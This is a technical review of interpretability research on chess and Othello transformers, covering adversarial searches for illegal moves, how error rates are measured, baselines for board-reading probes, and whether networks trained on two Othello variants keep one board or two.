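Random detours find common weaknesses but can miss rare ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for weaknesses directly, using chess. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal prefix, so one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. Their attacker plays White and makes only legal moves, and the network replies as Black with its top-ranked move. The strongest attacker looks one reply ahead. After a prefix $s$, it tries each legal move $a$ and plays the one that maximises

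$$\max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $W(sa)$ is the set of legal replies and $M$ is the probability that the network gives to each reply. In other words, it chooses the move after which some illegal reply looks most attractive to the network. A variant of the attack considers the total probability of all illegal replies.

Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on three sets of random games and three sets of skilled ones. Millionbase contains high-quality games. In the second set, the chess engine Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and the third contains human games from the website Lichess. The attacks began from 1,000 openings of ten moves, taken from each network's own training set. This table covers ordinary next-move training, with all figures in per cent:

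| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Network fails against random opponent | Network fails against total-probability search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.4 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

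None of the networks is sound. The networks trained on 10 million random games and on the Lichess games make legal moves at almost the same rate in unseen games, yet the search defeats one nearly every time and the other about half the time.

The ranking looks like the reverse of the Othello result, with networks trained on skilled games proving more robust. This is partly because the Lichess network tends to stay in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random moves, the original attack's success rate against this network rose from about 39 per cent to 67 per cent after 20 such moves and 86 per cent after 60.

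Game length also matters, because a shorter game gives a network fewer chances to make a mistake. Against a random opponent, games with the Lichess network lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, probably because the Lichess network wins quickly. An attack also counts as successful if the network wrongly predicts that the game has ended. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the original attack forced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and a wrong prediction of this kind in 50.2 per cent.

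Even so, these chess results don't support a simple rule that random games always teach legality better. The Lichess network withstood the attack better after 60 random moves than the random-game network did after ten. Random training has a clearer advantage on a different measure, which compares the whole set of moves that a network considers possible with the true set. If $W_M$ contains the moves to which the network gives at least 1 per cent, the agreement is

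$$\frac{|W \cap W_M|}{|W \cup W_M|}$$

Networks trained on random games matched the rules more closely on this measure than networks trained on skilled games. A network can avoid illegal moves by predicting only a few legal ones, as the Lichess network may do, but to match the full set of legal moves it must also predict those that good players avoid.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this explanation by training the networks on an even distribution over all legal moves instead of the move actually played. This improved the agreement, especially for skilled games, but the networks became unreliable after 150 moves. Longer games had been removed from the training sets, and the networks had come to depend on that limit. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network trained this way failed in 91.4 per cent of games, but these lasted about 132 moves on average after the opening, so the failure rate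 alone would make the new target look more harmful than it was.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess board from each network's last layer. They calculated which moves would be legal on the board decoded by the probe and compared these with the network's predictions. The moves calculated from the probe's board followed the rules better than the network's predictions did. The gap was most striking when they trained the network and probe together. On the large datasets, these probes were at least 99.98 per cent accurate, but the network's predictions still differed from the legal moves on the probe's board.

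In another attack, White chose moves to make the probe misread the board. The probe made more errors, but the attack defeated the Lichess network in only about 6 per cent of games, less often than a random opponent did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes recovered have little or no causal effect on most of the networks' predictions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probes read only the last layer, but a network could use a board representation in its middle layers to find the legal moves and no longer use it by the last. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers, and Balogh and Jelasity did not edit activations. The 1 per cent cut-off also creates disagreement when a network trained on skilled games gives a legal blunder a probability below 1 per cent. Their results do show that an accurate board reading does not guarantee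 legal play, so researchers need to test the two separately.

### Giving the network the board

A network can make an illegal move because it has lost track of the board or because it misapplies the rules to a board it has tracked correctly. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) remove the first possibility by giving their network a written description of the current position instead of the list of moves. They trained it to predict Stockfish's best move on more than 500 million positions. The training set excluded every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where one side had two bishops on the same colour of square.

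The network chose legal moves in all of the ordinary test positions. On the kinds of position missing from its training, it did nearly as well:

| Unfamiliar positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% |
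| Two to four rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% |

All four illegal moves in the puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king. The network played a legal move in 338 of the 342 puzzles with pinned pieces. So training only on strong moves can teach a network rules that carry over to unusual boards, at least when it is given the board position.

The result for shuffled starting positions is easy to achieve because the shuffle leaves the pawns in their usual places. A program that always moved the king's pawn two squares forward would score 100 per cent. A legality score should be compared with the score of a simple fixed strategy on the same positions.

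Balogh and Jelasity's networks saw only moves, so poor tracking of the board may explain their failures, but their error counts can't confirm this. Attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece clearly show a mistaken board. Attempts to move a blocked or pinned piece, which were among the most common errors, may or may not come from one. Network size may also matter, since Mészáros and colleagues' network is about three times as large. A fair comparison would train two networks of the same size on the same games, giving one the board and the other the moves.

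### How 0.01 per cent can become 7 per cent

Published error rates for Othello-GPT seem to conflict. In the original study, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an illegal-move probability that reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Both networks learned from 20 million random games.

The 7.1 per cent is easy to mistake for the chance of an illegal move at move 58 itself. It is actually a running total over the game. If $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves at move $t$, Cao and colleagues calculate

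$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} (1 - p_{t'})$$

for each game and average the results over the games that are still legal. A total of 7.1 per cent after 58 moves corresponds to an average of only about 0.13 per cent per move.

That is still 13 times the founding study's figure, because Cao and colleagues count all the probability on illegal moves, while the founding study counted only illegal moves that were ranked first. A network that puts 0.13 per cent of its probability on illegal moves and divides the rest equally among eight legal ones will never rank an illegal move first. But if it samples its moves from these probabilities, it will make an illegal move in about 7 per cent of games.

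| What researchers count | Source of the earlier moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked move is illegal | Held-out random games | 0.01% of positions |
| Illegal probability accumulated over a game | Network's own sampled moves | 7.1% by move 58 |
| Game contains a sampled illegal move | Network's own sampled moves | 11.5% of games |
| Top-ranked move is illegal at least once | Network's top moves, half replaced at random | 1% of games |

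The third row comes from 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues sampled from the network, 885 of which were legal throughout. Its figure is higher than the second row's partly because a game leaves the average after its first illegal move, which tends to remove games where the network was least certain. The last row is Vafa and colleagues' detour result. All four figures can be true of a single network, so a claim that Othello-GPT "plays legally" needs a stated measure.

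### Choosing the games and the tests

For a suite that compares rules, uniformly random games are the better default. They let researchers calculate the correct prediction exactly, and they force the network to learn about moves that skilled players never make. Skilled games are useful for testing whether a finding still holds when the data contain strategy as well as rules. For that comparison, researchers should train one network on random games and another on the same number of skilled games of similar length, then test each network from both random and skilled openings.

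The random games need checking. Cao and colleagues found that their published file of Othello games was sorted alphabetically and cut off at a size limit, so one of the four opening moves accounted for 10.78 per cent of the games instead of the 25 per cent that the board's symmetry requires. Counting the openings takes seconds and would reveal this imbalance. Changing the random seed also did not give them an independent sample, because their loading program shuffled only the first part of the file.

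Removing every game that starts with a particular move doesn't ensure that the test boards are unfamiliar to the network. The founding study removed all games that begin with C5, which prevents the network from memorising those move lists. But the training games can still include D6, C6, C5, which reaches the same board as C5, C6, D6. A test on unfamiliar boards has to exclude positions by their contents, as Mészáros and colleagues did with extra queens. In Othello, researchers could remove every game in which one player holds all four corners, then test the network on positions with that feature.

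Average and worst-case tests support different claims. A low error rate on random held-out games shows that a network usually plays legally, even if a search finds one illegal move. Claiming that the network has recovered the rules requires a search for illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues' lowest-ranked detours are a weak substitute for such a search. In chess, the same method defeated the network trained on 10 million random games 51.6 per cent of the time, less often than random moves did. The original one-reply search succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time. Othello-GPT's good scores under these detours therefore do not show how it would fare against a stronger attack.

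The same search could run on a network trained on two games, with one change to the definition of an illegal reply. After a prefix that could come from either game, a move that is legal in either one can be a correct prediction, so the attacker should count a reply as an error only if it is illegal in both. Once a move has ruled out one of the games, a reply that is legal only in that game is also an error.

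## What a board-reading probe has to beat

Tests of legal play use only a network's output, while probes are used to look for a record of the board inside it. A probe's accuracy is the share of squares it classifies correctly. On Othello, someone who could see which squares were occupied and tossed a coin for the colour of each disc would score about 73 per cent, so a probe's score of 75 per cent is only slightly better. An accuracy figure therefore needs a comparison with some simpler way of getting the answer, and different comparisons rule out different explanations of the score.

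### Guessing from the square and the turn

The simplest probe always guesses "empty", which is the most common state of an Othello square averaged over a game. Li and colleagues report an error rate of 52.95 per cent for this probe. A footnote in their paper gives the error as 47 per cent, but that is the accuracy. After $t$ moves, $60 - t$ squares are empty, so over the first 59 moves an average of 30 of the 64 squares, or 47 per cent, are empty.

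The move number helps predict what a square contains, because the board fills up at a steady rate. Guessing "empty" for the first 38 moves and the more common colour after that would be right at least 55 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues instead guessed the most common state of each square at each turn, based on 60,000 training games. These guesses were right 61.8 per cent of the time, even though they didn't depend on which moves had been played in the game being tested.

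### Untrained networks

Another comparison uses a network with the same structure but random weights. In Li and colleagues' best result, the probe's error rate was 26.2 per cent on the random network and 1.7 per cent on the trained one. The probe had the same capacity both times, so it can't have worked out the board by itself from the information about the moves that any network would carry.

The probe's error rate of 26.2 per cent on the untrained network is still much lower than guessing from the square and the turn would give. Even with random weights, each token has its own vector, and the attention heads mix in vectors from earlier positions, so the result contains information about which tokens have appeared, and therefore which squares are occupied. A probe that read occupancy perfectly and guessed the colours would be right on the 47 per cent of squares that are empty and on half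 of the other 53 per cent, or 73.5 per cent in total. The probe on the untrained network scored 73.8 per cent, so it probably read little besides occupancy.

An untrained network is a useful control only if the probe is fitted to it well. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of 34 to 37 per cent for a linear probe on an untrained network, while Li and colleagues report 71 to 73 per cent. Always guessing "empty" would score higher than Nanda and colleagues' probe, which suggests that the probe was badly fitted. Its accuracy is therefore a poor baseline for judging a trained network.

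Outscoring a probe on an untrained network also does not show what training added. A network might learn to record which player placed each disc without computing any flips, and a probe on that network would still easily outscore one on random weights.

### Random labels

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language network. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

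| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless control task. Dropout, which restrains a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help, but a much smaller hidden layer did. The control task can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has this small advantage because probes recognise individual words more easily there.

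Later work found problems with the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed random tag makes the task fairly trivial, and that pure memorisation solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution.

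Copying the method directly would make little sense for Othello, because giving each of the 60 tokens a random label would test whether a probe can identify the latest move, which has little to do with reading the board. Researchers have since designed random labels to control for the particular shortcut they are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a sequence, so information about position gives a probe no advantage.

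*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that would suit board games. The paper studies networks that track a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. In the control, each sequence is given the complete series of labels from another sequence. Probes trained on these swapped labels scored no better than guesses based on position in the sequence alone, about 50 per cent on the odd-or-even task, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97 per cent. The equivalent in Othello would pair each list of moves with the board history of a different game. A probe trained on those pairs should score about 62 per cent, the same as guessing from the square and the turn.

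Swapping the histories breaks every link between moves and boards, including the simple link between a disc and the player who placed it, so a probe that read only who placed each disc would also pass this test.

### A floor without flips

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests that possibility. A floor here is the accuracy a classifier reaches from a stated simple summary of the input, without the network's activations. Garg took the released Othello-GPT, generated 1,000 new random games, and drew eight positions from each. With 64 squares per position, that made 512,000 examples. Garg used 600 of the games to fit the classifiers and probes, 200 to choose between versions, and 200 for the final test.

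Garg used three summaries of the moves. Each includes everything in the one before, and none simulates a flip:

| Summary | What it adds | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | the move number and the square's location | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Recency | whether a player chose the square in the last four moves, which player, and the distance to the latest move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
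| Placement | whether anyone has ever played there, which player, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The opening E3, D3, C5 shows why placement alone can predict so much of the board. After these three moves, a record that keeps every disc in its original colour is wrong only about D5 and E4, which started white and are now black. It is right about D4, which has flipped twice, and about all the empty squares, so it matches the true board on 62 of 64 squares. The record becomes less accurate as a game goes on. Over whole games, the placement classifier is right about 64 per cent of occupied squares under the colour labels, and its overall score is 0.80 because that score includes the empty squares, which it classifies correctly.

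The classifier can still learn general facts about flipping. For example, a disc that was just placed can't have flipped yet, and a disc in a corner never flips. The placement summary includes each disc's age and location, so the classifier can learn which discs have probably changed colour without examining any line of discs.

### The arithmetic

Garg's normalised score measures how much of the range above the floor a probe recovers. In general the range ends at a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The moves determine an Othello board completely, so here the ceiling is 1:

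$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A probe at the floor scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Garg rounds the placement floors to 0.80 and 0.81, but the reported results imply values near 0.804 and 0.814. The linear black/white probe has an accuracy of 0.745, the nonlinear one 0.892, and the linear mine/theirs probe 0.986:

$$\frac{0.745 - 0.804}{0.196} = -0.30 \qquad \frac{0.892 - 0.804}{0.196} = 0.45 \qquad \frac{0.986 - 0.814}{0.186} = 0.92$$

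Another way to see the differences is to set aside the empty squares, which make up 46 per cent of Garg's examples. If every method gets those right, the rest of its score comes from telling the colours or owners of discs apart:

| Method | All squares | Occupied squares, approximately | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy plus a coin toss | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Linear probe, black/white | 0.745 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
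| Placement, black/white | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear probe, mine/theirs | 0.986 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe hardly does better than a coin toss on the colours. It also falls below the floor, for which Garg used a more flexible classifier, but even a linear classifier given the placement summary scores higher than the probe, at 0.76.

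### Why the labels matter so much

A negative score does not show that the network lacks the information. The linear mine/theirs probe reads the same network almost perfectly, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert its outputs into colours. The direction for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe can't make that conversion. Adding a hidden layer makes it possible, for instance through a unit that responds only when the disc is "mine" and Black is to move.

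So a probe's accuracy also depends on whether the researcher looks for the property in the form the network uses. Someone who tried only linear probes for colour would recover the board less accurately than they could from a list of who placed each disc, and might conclude that the network does not track flips.

The nonlinear probe's 45 per cent should also be read with caution. Garg fitted the probes for each square on about 4,700 positions, but the nonlinear probe, with its two hidden layers, has more than 160,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes have far fewer weights and still needed about 100,000 training samples to settle. Garg acknowledges that the small training set makes the probe scores, and therefore the normalised ones, lower bounds.

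Published probes with more training do much better against the same floor. Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7 per cent is an accuracy of 0.983 and a normalised score of 0.91. When Nanda and colleagues tested the original type of nonlinear probe on 1,000 held-out games, its best accuracy was 0.987, a normalised score of 0.93. The comparison is rough, since the floor comes from different games and might rise with more training data. Still, the 45 per cent figure seems to reflect a shortage of examples more than it reflects the network.

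### What is left of the original claim

The reanalysis rules out the linear black/white score as evidence that Othello-GPT tracks flips. Li and colleagues had already counted that score as a failure and based their claim on the nonlinear probe and the edits instead.

The nonlinear evidence looks weaker, but still stands, when the baseline is a record of who placed each disc instead of an untrained network. The baseline error falls from 26.2 to 19.6 per cent, so placement without flips accounts for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. The mine/theirs result is harder to attribute to the probe's own computation, because a linear probe has little capacity to compute flips. The edits to the network's activations test whether its predicted moves change, so they don't depend on a baseline.

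A high normalised score can't replace those edits, because a network can represent the flips fairly accurately without using that representation to choose its moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a linear mine/theirs probe was 90.8 per cent accurate after the first layer of an eight-layer network. Against Garg's floor, that is a normalised score of about 0.5, so one layer is enough to recover about half of what flips add. Probes on one-layer networks did about as well, but changing the board representation in those networks did not change their moves in the expected way.

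The early success of a single layer also suggests that the floor could be more demanding. Researchers could give the classifier a count of how often the opponent has played near a square since someone last placed a disc there, so that it can guess which discs have flipped. Garg notes that approximating flips would raise the floor and lower every normalised score. A classifier with the full move list and the rules of Othello would score 1 and leave no room for a probe to do better. The floor therefore depends on which summaries and classifiers the researcher allows. Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe scores and reporting several nested versions.

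Garg is the paper's only author and has no institutional affiliation, so a replication by another group would be valuable. Two of the figures already agree with independent work. The position floor of 0.62 matches Nanda and colleagues' 61.8 per cent, and the linear black/white accuracy of 0.745 is close to their 0.750. The main conclusion depends on the placement floor, which has not yet been checked in this way. Checking it would be easy, because computing a floor requires only the games and no network.

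### Each game in a suite needs its own floor

Garg studied only standard Othello, but the same reasoning applies to suites of games. If a variant flips fewer discs, more of them keep their original colour, so a record of who placed each disc matches the board more often and the placement floor rises. Suppose the floor is 0.80 in one game and 0.90 in another, and that probes reach an accuracy of 0.95 on both. The normalised scores are then 0.75 and 0.50, so the first probe recovers a much larger share of the flipping than the second, despite their equal raw accuracy.

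The extreme case is a game with no flips, like two of the four that Brodjian and colleagues studied. The record of placements is then identical to the board, so a baseline that uses only this record already gets a perfect score. A perfect probe score therefore isn't evidence that the network can update a disc after placing it.

In MetaOthello, the NoMidFlip variant should have a higher placement floor than Othello because it does not flip the middle discs of a trapped line of three or more. Shorter lines flip completely in both games, so the size of the difference depends on how often longer lines occur in random play, which researchers would have to measure.

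DelFlank is harder to predict. Trapped discs leave the board, so a square can become empty and be played again. A placement summary would have to record the latest disc on each square, and it would often mark empty squares as occupied. Empty squares are therefore harder for a probe to identify than in Othello, where discs are never removed. The most-common-class baseline changes too, because removing discs leaves more squares empty. Iago, the relabelled Othello, should have the same floors as Othello once researchers have translated its tokens back into squares.

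Comparing two networks on the same game is safer, because they share a floor. Chawla and colleagues report that board probes do somewhat worse on networks trained on two games than on networks trained on one. If the test games are the same, a floor would change the apparent size of that gap but not its direction. For the probe that estimates which game is in progress, they include a baseline trained only on the moves and their positions in the list. Board probes could be compared with a similar baseline for each game.

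A placement floor averaged over the whole board would still not be enough to judge a probe on conflicting squares. Suppose Black traps a line of three white discs that have never flipped. In Othello all three turn black, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white. A probe that read only who placed each disc would be right about the middle square in NoMidFlip and wrong in Othello, and its success in NoMidFlip could be mistaken for evidence that the network keeps a separate NoMidFlip board. To rule this out, researchers need to compute the placement floor for each game on the conflicting squares alone.

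## Changing the rules while keeping the tokens

MetaOthello has two variants that keep Othello's tokens but change its rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules. NoMidFlip stays close to Othello, while DelFlank departs from it within a few moves.

### One row of discs under three update rules

The opening D6, C6, B6, D3 is legal in Othello and leaves white discs on D3, D4 and D5, with a black disc on D6. Black now plays D2, which traps the three white discs. Applied to this row, the update rules of the three games give different results:

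| Row D | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Black's move | empty | white | white | white | black |
| Othello | black | black | black | black | black |
| NoMidFlip | black | black | white | black | black |
| DelFlank | black | empty | empty | empty | black |

NoMidFlip, as Chawla and colleagues define it, flips only the two ends of a trapped line. Its board can therefore differ from Othello's only after a player traps at least three discs in a line. The earliest this can happen is move 5, as it does here.

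That disc on D4 changes White's legal moves. In Othello, White has one disc left, on E4, and can play B7, C2, C4 or E6. In NoMidFlip, the white disc on D4 rules out C4 but makes D1, D7 and F6 legal. Both games offered the same moves up to this point, so if the training games were split equally between them, each game is still 50 per cent likely. The correct probabilities are 20.8 per cent each for B7, C2 and E6, 12.5 per cent for C4, and 8.3 per cent each for D1, D7 and F6. A network with only the Othello board would give C4 25 per cent, and one with only the NoMidFlip board would give it zero.

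DelFlank also changes the two other parts of the game. It starts from what Chawla and colleagues call an "open spread" of discs instead of four in the centre, and players may move next to any disc of their own colour, whether or not the move traps anything. Because deletion reopens squares, the same token can appear several times in one game, which never happens in Othello. Games could also run far beyond 60 moves, but the training data stops there.

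### How long a prefix stays ambiguous

The overlap between two games is the share of prefixes of a given length that are legal in both. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to remain ambiguous at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one beyond move 12. These numbers look extrapolated from a constant rate, not counted, because dividing 20 million by four once for each move gives 19,531 after five moves, 19.1 after ten and 1.2 after twelve. All 20 million games are public, so anyone could replace the estimates with counts.

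Overlap also depends on which game the prefixes come from. DelFlank usually offers many more moves than Othello, so a given prefix that is legal in both is much more likely to occur in random Othello play. The share of Othello games that are still ambiguous at move 10 must therefore be larger than the 19 in 20 million estimated for DelFlank, though Chawla and colleagues don't report it. They describe long ambiguous prefixes as functionally absent from the training data, but their estimate covers only the DelFlank half, and Othello games may still supply such prefixes. Almost none of these prefixes come from DelFlank games, so the network gains almost nothing from tracking the DelFlank board on them.

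It often remains unclear for many moves whether a game is Othello or NoMidFlip. For this pair, Chawla and colleagues measure the average entropy of the game's identity, which is one bit when both games are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. In the example above, the entropy is still one bit after Black plays D2. It falls to zero if White replies with C4, D1, D7 or F6. If White replies with B7, C2 or E6, Othello is 60 per cent likely and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The average after White's reply, weighted by how often each reply occurs, is 0.61 bits.

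Overlap and entropy can give opposite impressions of the same prefix. A list of 20 moves that is legal in both Othello and DelFlank counts as ambiguous by overlap, yet its entropy is almost zero, because DelFlank allows so many other moves that a DelFlank game would almost never produce this list.

### Does the network keep one board or two?

A small transformer can keep track of two hidden states at once. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned to predict the joint output of two random processes that influence each other. A linear probe on its last layer recovered the correct beliefs about both, with an R² (the share of variation the probe accounts for) of at least 0.992. Both processes were always running, though, whereas only one of the two board games is being played.

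Chawla and colleagues state their conclusion most strongly in a lay summary, where they write that the network reuses one shared board instead of keeping a separate picture for each game. Their first evidence comes from comparing two board probes at each layer of a two-game network, one trained on Othello games and the other on the variant's games. Each probe has 192 directions, three for every square. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

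The similarity between Othello and NoMidFlip is about 0.95 (an angle of 18 degrees) in the early and late layers. The similarity between Othello and DelFlank is only about 0.67 (48 degrees), but it rises above 0.90 in most layers after Procrustes alignment, which rotates one whole set of directions to fit the other. The same alignment gives random directions a similarity of about 0.68. The DelFlank directions therefore seem to be arranged relative to one another much as the Othello directions are, but rotated as a set.

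High similarity alone can't show that there is only one board, because two games that agree on most squares give their probes nearly the same labels. Suppose a network kept two records of who owns a disc, one for each game, in perpendicular directions. If the records agreed 97.5 per cent of the time and each contained noise with 30 per cent of the signal's variance, the best linear probe for either game would use both records to average out the noise, and the two probes would have a similarity of 0.95.

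An average over 192 directions may also hide which part of the representation the games share. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that they could rebuild the board directions in a standard Othello network from a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and a matrix that combines the two. Games with the same tokens could easily share the square vectors, which only identify locations, but combine them with colours differently. Fitting this kind of probe to each game would show that difference.

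### Editing one game's board with the other game's probe

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the network uses the two sets of directions interchangeably. They flipped or erased discs by steering at all eight layers, as Nanda and colleagues had done, but used one game's directions on the other game, such as the Othello probe's directions on a DelFlank game. In each pair of games, the other game's directions worked nearly as well as the game's own.

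This is surprising for DelFlank, given the similarity of 0.67, but the strength of the edit may explain it. If the two directions have equal length, adding the Othello one moves the activations two-thirds as far along the DelFlank direction as adding DelFlank's own. That could be enough if the edit is stronger than necessary. Chawla and colleagues used a single strength, which they had not fully optimised, and they acknowledge that editing all eight layers may overdo it. Repeating the test at lower strengths would settle this, because the Othello direction would then need about one and a half times the strength to have the same effect.

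A more serious problem is that the results give one overall error for each condition, without separating the squares on which the games conflict. On a square where both boards hold the same disc, an edit with either probe is meant to make the same change. Success there shows that the network encodes the boards of different games in a similar format, which it could do while tracking only one game at a time. It doesn't show what happens on a square like D4 after Black's D2, where the two boards differ and the correct prediction depends on both.

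The overall error could easily be low even if the other game's probe fails on squares where the games disagree. After D2, they disagree about one square in 64. Suppose that these conflicting squares make up 5 per cent of all edits, and that the other game's probe leaves 0.1 errors on the agreeing squares but has no effect on the conflicting ones, leaving 2.7. The average would be 0.23 errors, which would look nearly as good as the matched probe's 0.1 when compared with 2.7 without any edit.

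D4 also shows what a better test would look like. White gives C4 a probability of 12.5 per cent when both boards count equally. C4 is legal if D4 is black and illegal if it is white, so each possible edit has a predicted effect:

| Edit to D4 | C4 afterwards, with two separate boards | C4 afterwards, with one shared board |
|---|---|---|
| "black", Othello direction | 12.5% | 25% |
| "black", NoMidFlip direction | 25% | 25% |
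| "white", Othello direction | 0% | 0% |
| "white", NoMidFlip direction | 12.5% | 0% |

With two boards, two of the edits do nothing, because D4 is already black in Othello and already white in NoMidFlip. With one board, only the colour matters. These predictions assume that the edit doesn't change the network's estimate of which game is being played. In practice, the directions for the two games are so similar that an edit along one would also affect the other. The contrast would therefore be a matter of degree, and researchers would need to average over many conflicting squares. They should also compare the whole prediction with the correct mixture, because counting errors against one game's legal moves would penalise the network for moves that are legal in the other.

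Nobody would have to train anything for this test, because Chawla and colleagues have released both sets of board probes along with the network.

The test might also resolve what they call a key puzzle, which is that the network still distinguishes the games on ambiguous prefixes even though their edits suggest that the two boards are interchangeable. They suggest that nonlinear mechanisms may be responsible, but averaging would be a simpler explanation. The boards may be interchangeable on the squares where they agree, which dominate the overall error, but not on the few where they differ.

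### Where the two sets of directions differ

Chawla and colleagues probed conflicting squares, whose contents differ between the games after an ambiguous prefix, but did not edit them. They used the NoMidFlip probes from all eight layers. The layer 5 probe was the most accurate at every stage of the game, and accuracy fell as the game went on. The network therefore holds some information about the NoMidFlip board on these squares. A placement floor for the same squares would show how much of this information involves tracking flips.

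They also calculated how likely each square is to conflict after a random ambiguous prefix and compared this with the similarity of its Othello and NoMidFlip directions. The more likely a square was to conflict, the more its two directions differed. A straight-line fit accounted for 35 per cent of the variation between squares at layer 5 (R² = 0.35), 73 per cent at layer 6 and 95 per cent at layer 8. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical in the two games, as expected, because a square never becomes empty again once played on in either game. They conclude that the network uses extra capacity only for squares that are likely to conflict.

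The R² of 0.95 measures how regular the pattern is, not how large the differences are. Most of the differences must be small, because the average similarity is around 0.95. The results by layer also don't match what the economising explanation would suggest. If the directions moved apart to store both boards, the pattern should be clearest at the layer where the probes read conflicting squares best. That is layer 5, which has the lowest R² of the three layers. This mismatch may partly depend on the measure, because comparing the planes spanned by each square's "mine" and "theirs" directions gives an R² between 0.70 and 0.89 at every layer.

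The labels could also produce the pattern. The NoMidFlip probe is trained to give a different answer from the Othello probe on exactly the squares that conflict, so the more often a square conflicts, the more training makes the two probes' directions for it differ. This could happen in any network from which a linear probe can partly read both boards, even one trained only on Othello. That network would make a good control. Researchers could fit both probes to its activations on ambiguous prefixes and repeat the calculation. If the R² were as high there, the pattern would be weak evidence about the effects of mixed training. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) makes a similar comparison for regression problems, between a transformer trained on a mixture of two tasks and transformers trained on each task alone.

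### DelFlank's board on ambiguous prefixes

DelFlank gives a different result. On prefixes that are legal in both Othello and DelFlank, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 classifies about 67 per cent of squares correctly, while the Othello probe classifies about 99 per cent correctly. The DelFlank probe is very accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, so a faulty probe doesn't explain its low score here. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network has in effect selected the Othello board.

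If DelFlank starts with four discs, as Othello does, at least 50 of the 64 squares are empty after ten moves, and guessing "empty" everywhere would score at least 78 per cent. The probe's 67 per cent therefore doesn't mean it has recovered two-thirds of the DelFlank board, and on short prefixes it may do worse than a trivial guess. It may also be reading the Othello board, in which case its score reflects how many squares the two boards share. Comparing the probe's answers with the Othello board would test this directly. A match rate well above 67 per cent would be better evidence for selection than the low score is.

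The network may never have learned to keep a DelFlank board for these prefixes. By move 10, the correct prediction is almost exactly Othello's, and the DelFlank half of the data contains hardly any examples in which keeping the DelFlank board would help. The result is therefore reasonable given odds that strongly favor Othello, but it doesn't show what the network would do if the odds were closer.

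### Three changes in one variant

Chawla and colleagues label the Othello–NoMidFlip pair "high rule overlap" and the Othello–DelFlank pair "low rule overlap". Each of DelFlank's three rule changes could also affect how the network represents its board, so the labels could mislead readers into attributing every difference between the pairs to overlap.

The average similarity of 0.67 could come from deletion rather than from low overlap across all three kinds of direction. In DelFlank a square may be empty because its disc was deleted, so the network has to compute emptiness differently than in Othello. If the "mine" and "theirs" directions each had a similarity of 0.90 across the two games, a similarity of 0.21 for "empty" would bring the average down to 0.67. Reporting the three similarities separately would show whether this is the case.

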